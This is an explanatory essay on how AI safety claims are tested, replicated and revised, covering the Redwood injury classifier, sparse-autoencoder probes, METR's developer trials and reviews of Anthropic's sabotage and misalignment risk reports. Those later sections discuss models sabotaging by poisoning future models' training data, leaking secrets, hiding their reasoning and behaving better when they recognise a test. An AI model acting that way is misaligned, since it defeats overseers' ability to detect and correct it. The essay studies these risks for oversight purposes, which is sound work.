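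The method carries over to safety tests. Suppose that a model complies with 8 of 40 harmful requests without a new safeguard and with 1 of 40 when the safeguard is on. This difference of 17.5 percentage points is significant. If the true rate without the safeguard is 20%, a study of this size has a 33% chance of detecting a reduction of about 12 points, so 12 points is the threshold. Two other teams then repeat the test:

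- One team sends 20 requests with the safeguard and 20 without, and the model complies with four in each group. The safeguard seems to do nothing, but the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 21 points, so the check is inconclusive.
- The other team sends 100 requests with the safeguard and 100 without, and the model complies with 19 and 20 of them. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to 10 points, which is below the threshold.

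The larger follow-up refutes the claim that the safeguard cuts compliance by 17.5 points, but not the claim that it helps a little. The weaker claim is unsupported because the original study was too small to detect a small effect reliably.

Simonsohn's rule of thumb is that a follow-up should be 2.5 times as large as the original, which gives it about an 80% chance of ruling out the threshold effect if the true effect is zero. The 33% threshold is arbitrary, as Lakens acknowledges, and other ways of drawing the line can give opposite answers. *Accepting the Null* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes a 14-participant replication of a study that had reported an enormous effect. The replication found a small effect with a very wide interval, so it is inconclusive under the small-telescopes test. Under a Bayesian method whose starting assumption is an effect as large as the original, the same data are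 strong evidence of no effect. Simonsohn prefers the small-telescopes line but calls this "a matter of taste, not fact."

For a safety claim, a line based on what matters is usually better than one based on what an earlier study could detect. In equivalence testing, researchers decide in advance which effects would be too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. In an example from Lakens, researchers want to check that carrying heavy boxes tires people without changing their mood, and they regard differences of less than half a point on the mood scale as unimportant. With 15 people in each group, mood is 0.32 points lower among those who carried boxes, and the interval runs from 0.99 lower to 0.35 higher. The data rule out neither zero nor a difference that matters, so the result is inconclusive. With the same averages and 200 people in each group, the interval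 would run from 0.50 to 0.14 lower, and the researchers could say that carrying boxes affected mood, but by too little to matter.

Suppose the safeguard's developer thinks it worth having only if it cuts compliance by at least 5 points. The follow-up, with 100 requests in each group, can't rule out a reduction of that size. If the safeguard does nothing, the team would need about 800 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point reduction.

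The verdict on M also depends on where the line is set. M refused 92% of the 200 new requests in English, with an interval of 87% to 95%. With the line at 83%, that result supports the tester's claim of "about 95%". But the company in the earlier example will accept a model only if it refuses at least 90%, and the interval includes values on both sides of 90%, so for the company the same follow-up is inconclusive. If M still refused 92%, it would take about 900 requests to settle the matter. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) propose a procedure that suits such cases, called three-sided testing. It checks simultaneously whether a result is significantly below, within or above a range set in advance.

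The rule used to judge a claim can strongly affect the verdict. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues retested 274 claims from 164 papers. By the usual standard of a significant result in the same direction, 49.3% of the papers held up. Across the 13 standards the researchers tried, that share ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, partly because the standards did not all apply to the same papers. Even so, someone could have chosen a respectable standard to support either a pessimistic or an optimistic headline. Anyone checking a safety claim should therefore state the rule before seeing the results.

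Tyner and colleagues also warn that a failed replication doesn't necessarily discredit the original finding. The replication may have been badly designed, missed the effect by chance, or differed from the original in a way that nobody thought important. Hedges and Schauer add that a test of whether two studies disagree is weaker than either study's own test for an effect. Unless both studies are unusually powerful, with about a 98% chance of detecting the effect, a single replication can't clearly settle whether the result replicated. M's drop from 95% to 60% is large enough to be an exception, but many disagreements between safety tests are much smaller.

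### Whether "qualified" can rescue any claim

The main objection to this scale is that "qualified" makes it too easy to avoid "refuted". Whenever a follow-up goes against their claim, the original researchers can find some difference between the two studies and say the claim holds only under the original conditions. In the extreme case, M's tester could narrow the claim to "M refused 38 of these 40 requests on that Tuesday", which no follow-up could contradict.

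A psychology paper predicted that women with partners would prefer men who were already attached, except when the women were most fertile. A replication project failed to find the effect, and Bressan, one of the original researchers, defended the finding by limiting it to Italians. Gelman (2015), in *To understand the replication crisis*, objected that the published theory had not mentioned Italians. Gelman also asked what would have happened if the replication had succeeded. The original researchers would probably not have objected that the effect shouldn't appear in people who weren't Italian.

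One reply is that a narrower claim should count only if the researchers stated it in advance or somebody has since confirmed it on new data. Narrowing a claim to fit old data is too easy. Suppose that M refuses 60% of requests whatever their topic or style, and that a tester sorts 200 results into 20 groups of ten by topic and style. There is a 61% chance that at least one group will contain nine or more refusals. The tester could then report that M is about 90% reliable on, say, politely worded questions about explosives. Testing M on enough new requests of that kind would show that it refuses about 60% of them too.

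Researchers can sometimes test a claim with existing data instead of collecting new data. In 1983, Schwarz and Clore reported that people are more satisfied with their lives when someone phones them on a sunny day than on a rainy one. An Australian survey with 90,000 observations later found essentially no effect of weather. The original researchers had chosen unusual days, such as the first sunny ones after a long grey spell, so a defender could say that the effect appears only when the weather changes. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, tested that defence. In the original data, people were unhappy on rainy days that came several days into a rainy period, when the weather wasn't changing, and were not especially happy on the first sunny days. An American study of a million people looked specifically at unseasonable days and changes in the weather, and found no larger effect on those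 days.

Simonsohn concluded that the evidence was overwhelmingly against an effect of current weather on reported life satisfaction. But he added that this didn't refute the theory that inspired the study, that people use their mood as information when they judge their lives. Similarly, a failed replication of a blackmail experiment might refute a claim about one model's behaviour without refuting the theory that models act out stories they have learned.

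The requirement of advance notice or new data has two weaknesses. A researcher can list so many exceptions in advance that hardly any result would count against the claim, which is also the problem with stock caveats. And if the developer has withdrawn the model, collecting new data may be impossible. The honest course is then to call the original claim refuted and the narrower one unsupported, even though the narrower one may be a good hypothesis that nobody can currently test.

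The other reply is that the surviving claim should still support the use that people made of the original. This requirement rules out narrowing the claim to one particular Tuesday. It also explains why M's 60% refusal rate refutes the claim instead of weakening it. "M refuses most requests on these topics" is true, but a company that can tolerate a 10% failure rate can't use a model that fails 40% of the time.

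But people use the same claim for different purposes, so this test could give each reader a different verdict. A council in Wales would care how M behaves in Welsh, for example, while a bank in London might not. It is probably best to judge the claim by how its publisher used it, which is usually clear from the abstract or conclusion. If M's developer cited the 95% to justify selling M to English-speaking customers, the result in Welsh doesn't weaken that argument. If the developer cited it to justify a release in Wales, the surviving claim about English doesn't support the release, and the verdict should be "refuted".

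The two replies work best together, because a narrower claim can pass a fresh test and still be useless, like a well-confirmed refusal rate for a single wording, or be very useful but have no evidence beyond the data that suggested it. M's result in English passes a fresh test, since the 184 refusals came from new requests, and it is also useful if the developer sells M only in English.

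## Researchers who revised their own published claims

Researchers are well placed to check their own claims because they have the data and know where the study was weakest, but they also have the most to lose from a bad verdict. Several groups have still publicly revised claims about their own AI work. These cases are known because the researchers disclosed them, so they can't be used to estimate how often others keep quiet.

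### Redwood Research's injury filter

In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to build an AI system that would continue stories without ever injuring a character. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) described a classifier that estimated how likely each continuation was to contain an injury. The system rejected any continuation that scored above a very low threshold. The team then used adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that fool a model and researchers train the model on what they find.

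In the headline result, filtering cut the rate of injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%. The test set had 100,033 passages, but the 0.003% came from two failures, so the true rate could easily have been three times as high. That rate was also measured before any adversarial training, so it is evidence for the strict threshold rather than for the method in the paper's title. After adversarial training the rate was 0.002%, but the error bars were too wide to show an improvement.

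Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool deliberately. Hired attackers, using a tool that suggested word changes, took 13 minutes to find each failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. A commenter on Redwood's blog post about the project asked whether the training had worked, given that it had only doubled the attackers' effort.

Four months after the first version of the paper, Redwood mostly agreed with the commenter. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Daniel Ziegler wrote that the team had wanted a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and that they "fell well short of that target". One researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. Ziegler wrote that "the tone of our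 original blog post was too positive" and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression.

A better-run project might have got better results, so the team didn't conclude that adversarial training fails. Most of the attackers' examples had been borderline, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with its best tool.

Redwood also revised its estimate of how much the tool helped attackers. In the first version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that it made attackers ten times as productive, based on "an informal experiment". For the final version, they timed attackers with and without the tool. Attackers took 13 minutes with it and 20 without it against the original classifier, and 26 and 44 minutes against the final one. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, the gain is less than threefold.

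| Redwood's claim | What Redwood reported later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The tool makes attackers ten times as productive | It makes them 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast | Refuted |
| Adversarial training makes the classifier more robust | Attackers need about twice as long, but blatant injuries still get through | Qualified |
| The project is progress towards techniques that may substantially reduce deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it is being trained or tested | The project produced "much less alignment progress than we hoped" | Unsupported |

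The 0.003% figure isn't in the table because nobody has rechecked it. It may well be right, but readers could take it as a measure of the system's general reliability, when it applied only to ordinary stories that nobody had written to fool the classifier. The final abstract leaves it out.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, changed its mind about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Many researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept the model uses, such as harmful intent. The team had invested heavily in the method and had released a set of these networks, called Gemma Scope, for others to use.

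In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether the method was useful for a practical task. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They used 4,046 prompts for training and another 3,850 from other sources for testing, including jailbreaks absent from the training set. An ordinary probe could use all of the model's activity, while an autoencoder probe could use only a few features. The team expected the autoencoder probe to do better on the unfamiliar prompts because it had less opportunity to learn quirks of the training set.

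Instead, the ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts, while autoencoder probes with several features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers wondered whether the autoencoders did worse because they had not learned from real chats, so they trained them further on chat data. This helped, but the ordinary probe still did better.

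The prediction is therefore refuted for this task and model. The team concluded more broadly that autoencoders are "unlikely to be a magic bullet" and moved most of its effort elsewhere. It called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own" and also relied on other groups' failures to find uses for the method. The team had used autoencoders to spot formatting quirks in its training prompts, and it didn't call them useless. The hope that autoencoders would transform interpretability is best classed as unsupported.

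Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the probing test was a poor way to judge autoencoders. Even an autoencoder that found all of a model's concepts perfectly might not make a better probe, so he saw the result as evidence about the value of interpretability in general. His argument is a good reason not to conclude from the probes alone that autoencoders find the wrong concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested that more directly, using artificial data with known features, and three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features.

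A related project is a clearer case of researchers revising a published result. Its team had posted promising findings about autoencoder probes, but a few months later they announced in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that the results were "now substantially more negative" and that they had been "initially tricked by promising results". Each time autoencoders seemed to be ahead, the advantage disappeared when the team searched harder for a good conventional method. The full study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), refutes the claim that autoencoders have a consistent advantage in difficult probing tasks, but leaves open whether they help with other tasks. This study and DeepMind's share two authors, so they shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

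### METR's trial with software developers

METR studies how much AI helps programmers partly because faster programming could speed up AI development. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who knew their projects well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

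The paper's introduction names three conclusions that the results don't support:

- that the AI tools of early 2025 are useless in other realistic settings
- that future models won't speed up these same developers
- that better prompting or customised tools couldn't already do so

METR (2025) later explained its choice of headline. It considered leading with the gap between what developers believed and what happened, which was statistically stronger than the slowdown and more likely to hold elsewhere. But METR's staff generally believed that AI was improving fast, and they worried that playing down the slowdown would let that belief distort the report. They kept the slowdown as the headline and put as many conditions as they could into the title and subtitle of the main chart. They did so because many readers had misunderstood an earlier METR paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete.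 Those readers thought it covered all tasks, when it covered only software tasks that a program can score, and METR wished it had made this clearer in its blog post.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

| Trial | Developers | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
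|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR had little faith in the new numbers. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the no-AI tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took.

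Most of these problems would hide a benefit from AI, because the missing people and tasks were those for which AI seemed most useful. METR therefore thought that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. A rough calculation also supports this view. If the returning developers' true result had not changed between the trials, a change as large as theirs would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the calculation treats the two estimates as independent and ignores the six of the original 16 developers who are missing, so it is weak evidence.

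The first trial's claim was about early-2025 tools, so a trial of later tools can't refute it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed the public data and reproduced the 19% slowdown. Other reasonable calculations gave 24%, or 34% without a correction for a chance imbalance between the two sets of tasks. This supports the claim that AI slowed these developers down, though the interval starts at 2% and a reanalysis can't reveal faults in the data. Lijo also calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because each developer did each task only once, with or without AI.

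The first trial, of 16 people working on projects they knew very well, did not support the broader claim that AI slows programmers down. The second trial is inconclusive about whether late-2025 tools sped programmers up.

METR has since looked for other ways to measure the effect. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI (METR, 2026). Surveys avoid the problem of finding people willing to work without AI. But the developers in METR's first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect, which is a strong reason to be careful with the survey answers.

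Lijo's paper corrects a benchmark that Lijo proposed in April 2026 for measuring the time that AI saves. In October, Lijo called the benchmark "wrong in ways worth stating plainly". One of its measures is refuted because it added the time spent redoing failed work to completion times that already included it. Two headline numbers didn't match their sources and are unsupported, at least as Lijo first presented them. Lijo withdrew the whole proposal and published a list of corrections, with code that tests them.

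### Why researchers seldom revise their claims in public

Psychologists have studied self-correction more than AI researchers have. The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own findings. It accepted statements only if the problem was one of theory or method and the researcher took responsibility for it. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer et al., 2021) presents the 13 statements received, along with a survey of 316 scientists from various fields, 44% of whom had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. More than half of those attributed the loss to a mistake or misjudgement by the researchers, but few of the doubts had become public.

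The 44% figure comes from people who chose to answer a survey about losing confidence in their own findings, so it may be too high for scientists in general. Even if the real share were half that, researchers would privately doubt thousands of their own published findings.

The fear for one's reputation that keeps some researchers quiet about their mistakes seems to be exaggerated. In 2015 Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg asked 281 published scientists to imagine that somebody had failed to replicate a finding. The scientists overestimated how much this would damage a researcher's reputation. They also thought better of a researcher who then admitted being wrong than of one who didn't.

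That study used imaginary cases, but evidence from real careers is similar. *The Retraction Penalty*, a 2013 study by Susan Feng Lu and colleagues, found that after a retraction, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with similar papers. Authors who had reported the error themselves saw no such loss. This doesn't prove that self-reporting protects a reputation, because self-reported errors are usually honest, while other retractions often involve fraud.

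The AI cases suggest some conditions that make revision easier. Redwood, DeepMind and the autoencoder probing team all announced their revisions in forum posts, which take days to publish, while journal articles take months. DeepMind's researchers were about to work on something else and had a reason to explain why. METR points out that, as an independent nonprofit, it can publish results without worrying about profit or trade secrets. A company that has already released a model based on a safety claim has much more to lose by withdrawing the claim.

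Rewards also influence whether researchers revise their claims. LessWrong's moderators featured the DeepMind post partly because it reported negative results and described a change of direction. Kantamneni and colleagues, who had "really wanted SAEs to win", got a paper into a leading machine-learning conference. It is harder to earn credit for admitting "we were too enthusiastic" without a new experiment.

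Revising a claim also takes work. Redwood had to pay attackers to work without the tool before it could replace its informal tenfold estimate with a measured one. Few researchers will do this for a project they have already left unless somebody asks them to.

### The LessWrong annual review

Each winter since 2019, the online forum LessWrong has held a review of posts from the previous calendar year, so that people judge them with about a year's hindsight. Users nominate posts, review them and vote on which were most valuable. The site invites authors to review their own posts, say what they would now change, and edit the text. Much AI safety research appears on LessWrong first, or only there, so the review covers some work that no journal would revisit.

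A review of past posts gives authors a respectable occasion to admit a mistake, and it can reward those who already have. In the review of posts from 2022, one user praised Redwood's *Takeaways* because it "avoided doubling down" on presenting the research favourably. But Redwood had corrected itself more than a year before that review.

The review has serious gaps as a way of catching false claims. A post needs nominations to get much attention, and people tend to nominate posts they liked, so an influential but mistaken post that everyone has quietly stopped believing may get little scrutiny. Reviewers seldom rerun experiments. The votes rank posts by value rather than judging particular claims, and a post can deserve a high place for an interesting idea even if its main number is wrong. The review also can't correct papers, news stories and company documents that have already repeated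 a claim.

### Whether corrections reach readers

After February 2026, some papers still cited METR's first trial without the later estimates from its second. In July, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) listed the first trial's 19% slowdown under "more recent evidence" on AI coding tools. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), from October, and *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), from November, also gave only the 19% figure. All three described the trial correctly and mentioned that the developers were experienced or worked on their own projects. But those sentences would give readers an outdated impression of how AI tools affected programmers in late 2026.

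Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) misread the second trial in *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming. They wrote that it left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", but the estimate had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster. A minus sign probably caused the confusion. METR measures the change in time taken, so it wrote the speed-up as −18%. The review uses minus signs for slowdowns and lists the two trials as −19% and −18%. The review also plots the second result among the harms of AI.

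Some people made the opposite mistake and posted that the second trial proved an 18% boost, although METR had said the data were too unreliable to show that. Bowley (2026) responded to these posts in *METR's developer productivity research*.

Redwood's corrections had mixed success. The final paper reports that adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed by attackers without the tool, from 20 to 44 minutes. On the conference's web page, the abstract by Ziegler and colleagues still gives this as "tripling". Tripling is within the margin of error, but it isn't what the team measured, and many people read only the abstract.

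The note about the blog post's tone reached later audiences much more reliably, because Redwood put it at the top of the original post. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later made an audio version of the post, *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*, for its students. The recording opens with Redwood's warning that the tone was "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results".

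## Internal audits of company safety claims

Before it publishes a safety claim, a company can have employees who had no part in making the claim decide whether to re-examine it. A researcher who doubts an old result usually has to make that decision alone.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an early model for internal audits, with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The auditors work out what an AI system is for and whom it could harm, trace who built it, gather the records, test it, and compare the results with the company's stated principles. Internal auditors aren't independent, but they can see material that outsiders normally can't, such as training data and unreleased versions. The audit mainly informs the company's decision about release, so the public may never see the result. Anthropic's reports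 on the risks of its models are the fullest public example of internal auditing at an AI developer.

### The pilot sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, meaning actions that a misaligned model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from that summer's models to be "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic released the report with an internal audit by its Alignment Stress-Testing team and an external review by METR.

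Anthropic (2025) first claims that Claude Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks when it attempts them, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist between conversations. The report then examines nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or skewing decisions inside a government. For each, it estimates how much protection comes from the model's limited abilities, its goals, the company's safeguards or something specific to that route. The route Anthropic could least rule out was a model deliberately leaking company secrets, which was also the furthest from catastrophe.

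The claim covered only Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which were already out when the report appeared. Anthropic gave no probability because its staff didn't understand the nine routes well enough to agree on a figure. No release depended on the outcome. The company wrote the report as practice, since Opus 4 had not reached the level of ability at which Anthropic's safety framework requires one.

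Daniel Ziegler, who had written Redwood's *Takeaways* three years earlier, wrote the internal audit with Evan Hubinger. Their team could read everything the report's writers had, including the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account from Anthropic's side, describes the team as checking all the facts, reanalysing many of the results and writing what amounted to a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. According to Bowman and colleagues, the audit team and METR's reviewers both endorsed the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman's group accepted most of the criticisms and thought that more time would have settled some of the remaining disagreements.

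METR began work on August 20, when Anthropic sent it a full draft of the sabotage risk report with the proposed redactions marked. It received a draft of the internal audit soon afterwards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its agreement would depend. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide an ability, and that METR knew about every tool or technique that made the model more capable. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers.

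At least one answer was too confident. Anthropic first wrote that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for what it writes may stop writing down what drives its behaviour. Anthropic's staff could have discovered the problem themselves, but they looked more closely only after METR, an outside organisation, asked for details. They found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and Anthropic revised parts of the report.

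METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether they would give the same ones. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who contradicted nothing important. If one employee in ten knew of something that contradicted the answers, an interview with one employee chosen at random would miss it nine times out of ten.

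### How METR grades a claim

METR selected 16 claims from the pilot report and graded each on three criteria. Adequacy of information is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and is suitably cautious. Agreement is whether METR itself thinks the claim has strong support, from the report or elsewhere.

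The first two grades depend on the problems METR found. A claim is graded "sufficient" if it has no issues worse than minor, meaning they are very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A claim is graded "non-critical" if it has a significant issue, which creates real uncertainty about the claim, but the key conclusion still holds. A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion. These are five of the 16 rows, with the claims in plainer words.

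| Claim about Opus 4 | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It adds little risk by poisoning future models' training data | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |
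| Its deployment adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |

METR gave the claim about hidden reasoning a "mostly agree" because Anthropic hadn't said how complex a task had to be. METR thought a model might need no written reasoning for something simple, such as noticing that it was in a test. METR accepted the conclusion on data poisoning but complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of the sabotage.

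In the last row, METR found significant problems with both the reasoning and the information, and only mostly agreed with two of the three general claims underlying the conclusion, but still agreed with the conclusion itself. These judgments are consistent because Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models were enough to make a catastrophe unlikely even if some of Anthropic's other arguments failed. A single overall grade would have hidden either the agreement or the problems. In the terms used here, poor marks in the first two columns suggest that a claim is "unsupported", while only the third column bears on whether it is true.

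One weakness of the grid is that it measures every issue against the key conclusion. When a model is plainly too weak to cause a catastrophe, even a bad flaw in the argument can't be critical, though the same flaw might be critical in a report on a much more capable model. The absence of critical issues therefore doesn't show that the method is ready for stronger models. METR's wording was also looser than its grid. Its review describes the risk as "low" in one place and "very low" in another. That seemed harmless in 2025, but ten months later Anthropic treated the two as different ratings.

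An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of the published issues were new, so more than half of the original 23 must have been removed. Anthropic says its edits during the review mostly clarified the existing situation and did not introduce new safeguards. The drop is therefore evidence that the report became clearer and better argued, not that Opus 4 became safer. Readers of the final version can't tell which significant issues the report once had.

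### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR found a better way to handle revisions by publishing reviews of both the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It recommended the review of the February version, which judged the report as METR first received it. METR had seen the full report and a draft of the internal audit, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

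METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It again had doubts about the argument, and considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. Its main concern was that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test. Anthropic's assessment had already missed some minor misbehaviour.

METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. This is reasonable evidence for someone judging the model in March, but Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release the model. The absence of incidents is also fairly weak evidence, because it rules out only rates above about three incidents in a period of that length, by the same arithmetic that gave a limit of 3/n for a perfect score. The lack of new displays of ability is probably stronger evidence,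 because so many users were trying to get the most out of the model.

METR's next review, published in May, covered automated research and development. AI systems that could do the work of researchers might speed up progress in dangerous fields or in AI itself. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. Its models already scored close to the maximum on most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

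METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds several faults with this survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined on the form as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% and someone who put it at one in a thousand would have given the same answer. Even if every employee had chosen it, the survey would not have shown that the chance was very low.

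The wording may also have nudged employees towards reassuring answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a level of ability in Anthropic's framework that would require stronger safeguards, and its opening line described the survey as a main input to deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

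Five of the 16 employees nevertheless chose a higher answer. Anthropic then messaged those five to clarify their answers, and reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It said that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had changed their minds on reflection. That may well be true, and METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. But Anthropic checked only the higher answers for mistakes, so an employee who had misread the question and ticked "unlikely" would have kept that answer.

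One of the five still didn't answer the question directly, so the accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one didn't say. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. It published that review alongside an updated one, which dropped the point because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR classed the sample size as a minor issue and the coarse answers as a significant one. Even if 1,600 employees had ticked "unlikely", their answers could have meant any chance from zero to 50%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. After its 2025 trial with software developers, it also doubted that employees could judge the matter accurately.

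METR raised two problems besides the survey. Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. Anthropic also reasoned that Opus 4.6 posed little risk if it could not fully automate research. METR marked its agreement with that step "uncertain". Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

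METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish that the risk was very low, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because it had also tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. "METR rejects Anthropic's safety case" and "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would both have been defensible headlines, but either one alone would have misled readers.

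### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to July 15. It raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists by ai.rud.is, also notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" with noticeably less confidence than before, because models had outgrown its best tests.

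The change from "very low" to "low" doesn't show that the old rating was wrong, since the reports of October 2025 and early 2026 were about weaker models. Anthropic thought the evidence on the newer models could still plausibly support "very low", so choosing "low" was cautious. But neither phrase has a fixed numerical meaning, so readers can't tell from the ratings how much the risk changed.

The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may notice gaps that people have missed, and its review costs almost nothing. But Claude is far from independent, because it is the subject of the assessment. Its comments are most useful if it is trustworthy, which is what the assessment is meant to determine.

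In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which the reviewers call relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

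How long a low risk rating remains valid depends on the reason for it. If the risk were low because alignment training worked, the next model might well be safe too, provided that Anthropic trained it in a similar way. A rating based on the models' limited abilities becomes weaker with each more capable model. Quoting METR's agreement that the risk is low without giving the reason turns a judgement about July's models into a much broader one.

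In November METR returned to automated research with far more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a warning is supposed to come before the danger. The threshold finding may be more important to a regulator.

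METR's opinion of the level of risk thus stayed close to Anthropic's for a year, while its opinion of the arguments mostly worsened. Part of this may be because the reviews covered different risks and gave METR different access. But the models also became more capable over that year, so METR could rely less on their weakness to make up for gaps in the argument.

### How much independence the reviewers have

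None of these reviews rejected Anthropic's rating. How much that should reassure people depends on how readily the reviewers would have endorsed a false one. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, and the reviewers endorse 95% of true claims. Their endorsement should raise the reader's confidence to 95% if they endorse 20% of false claims, but only to 84% if they endorse 70% of them.

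Nobody outside Anthropic knows which figure is closer for its internal team. The team's members depend on the company for their pay and work alongside the people they criticise. The pilot was also an easy test of their independence, because no release depended on it. The stakes have since risen, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that by November 2026 the company was preparing for what could be the largest public share sale in history.

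A company could measure its auditors' skill by planting errors in a draft and counting how many they find. Anthropic already does something similar with models, training a hidden flaw into a model and asking auditors to find it. METR objected that those flaws were common and easy to trigger, so finding them was little evidence that auditors could find subtle ones. For the same reason, the errors planted in a draft would need to be subtle.

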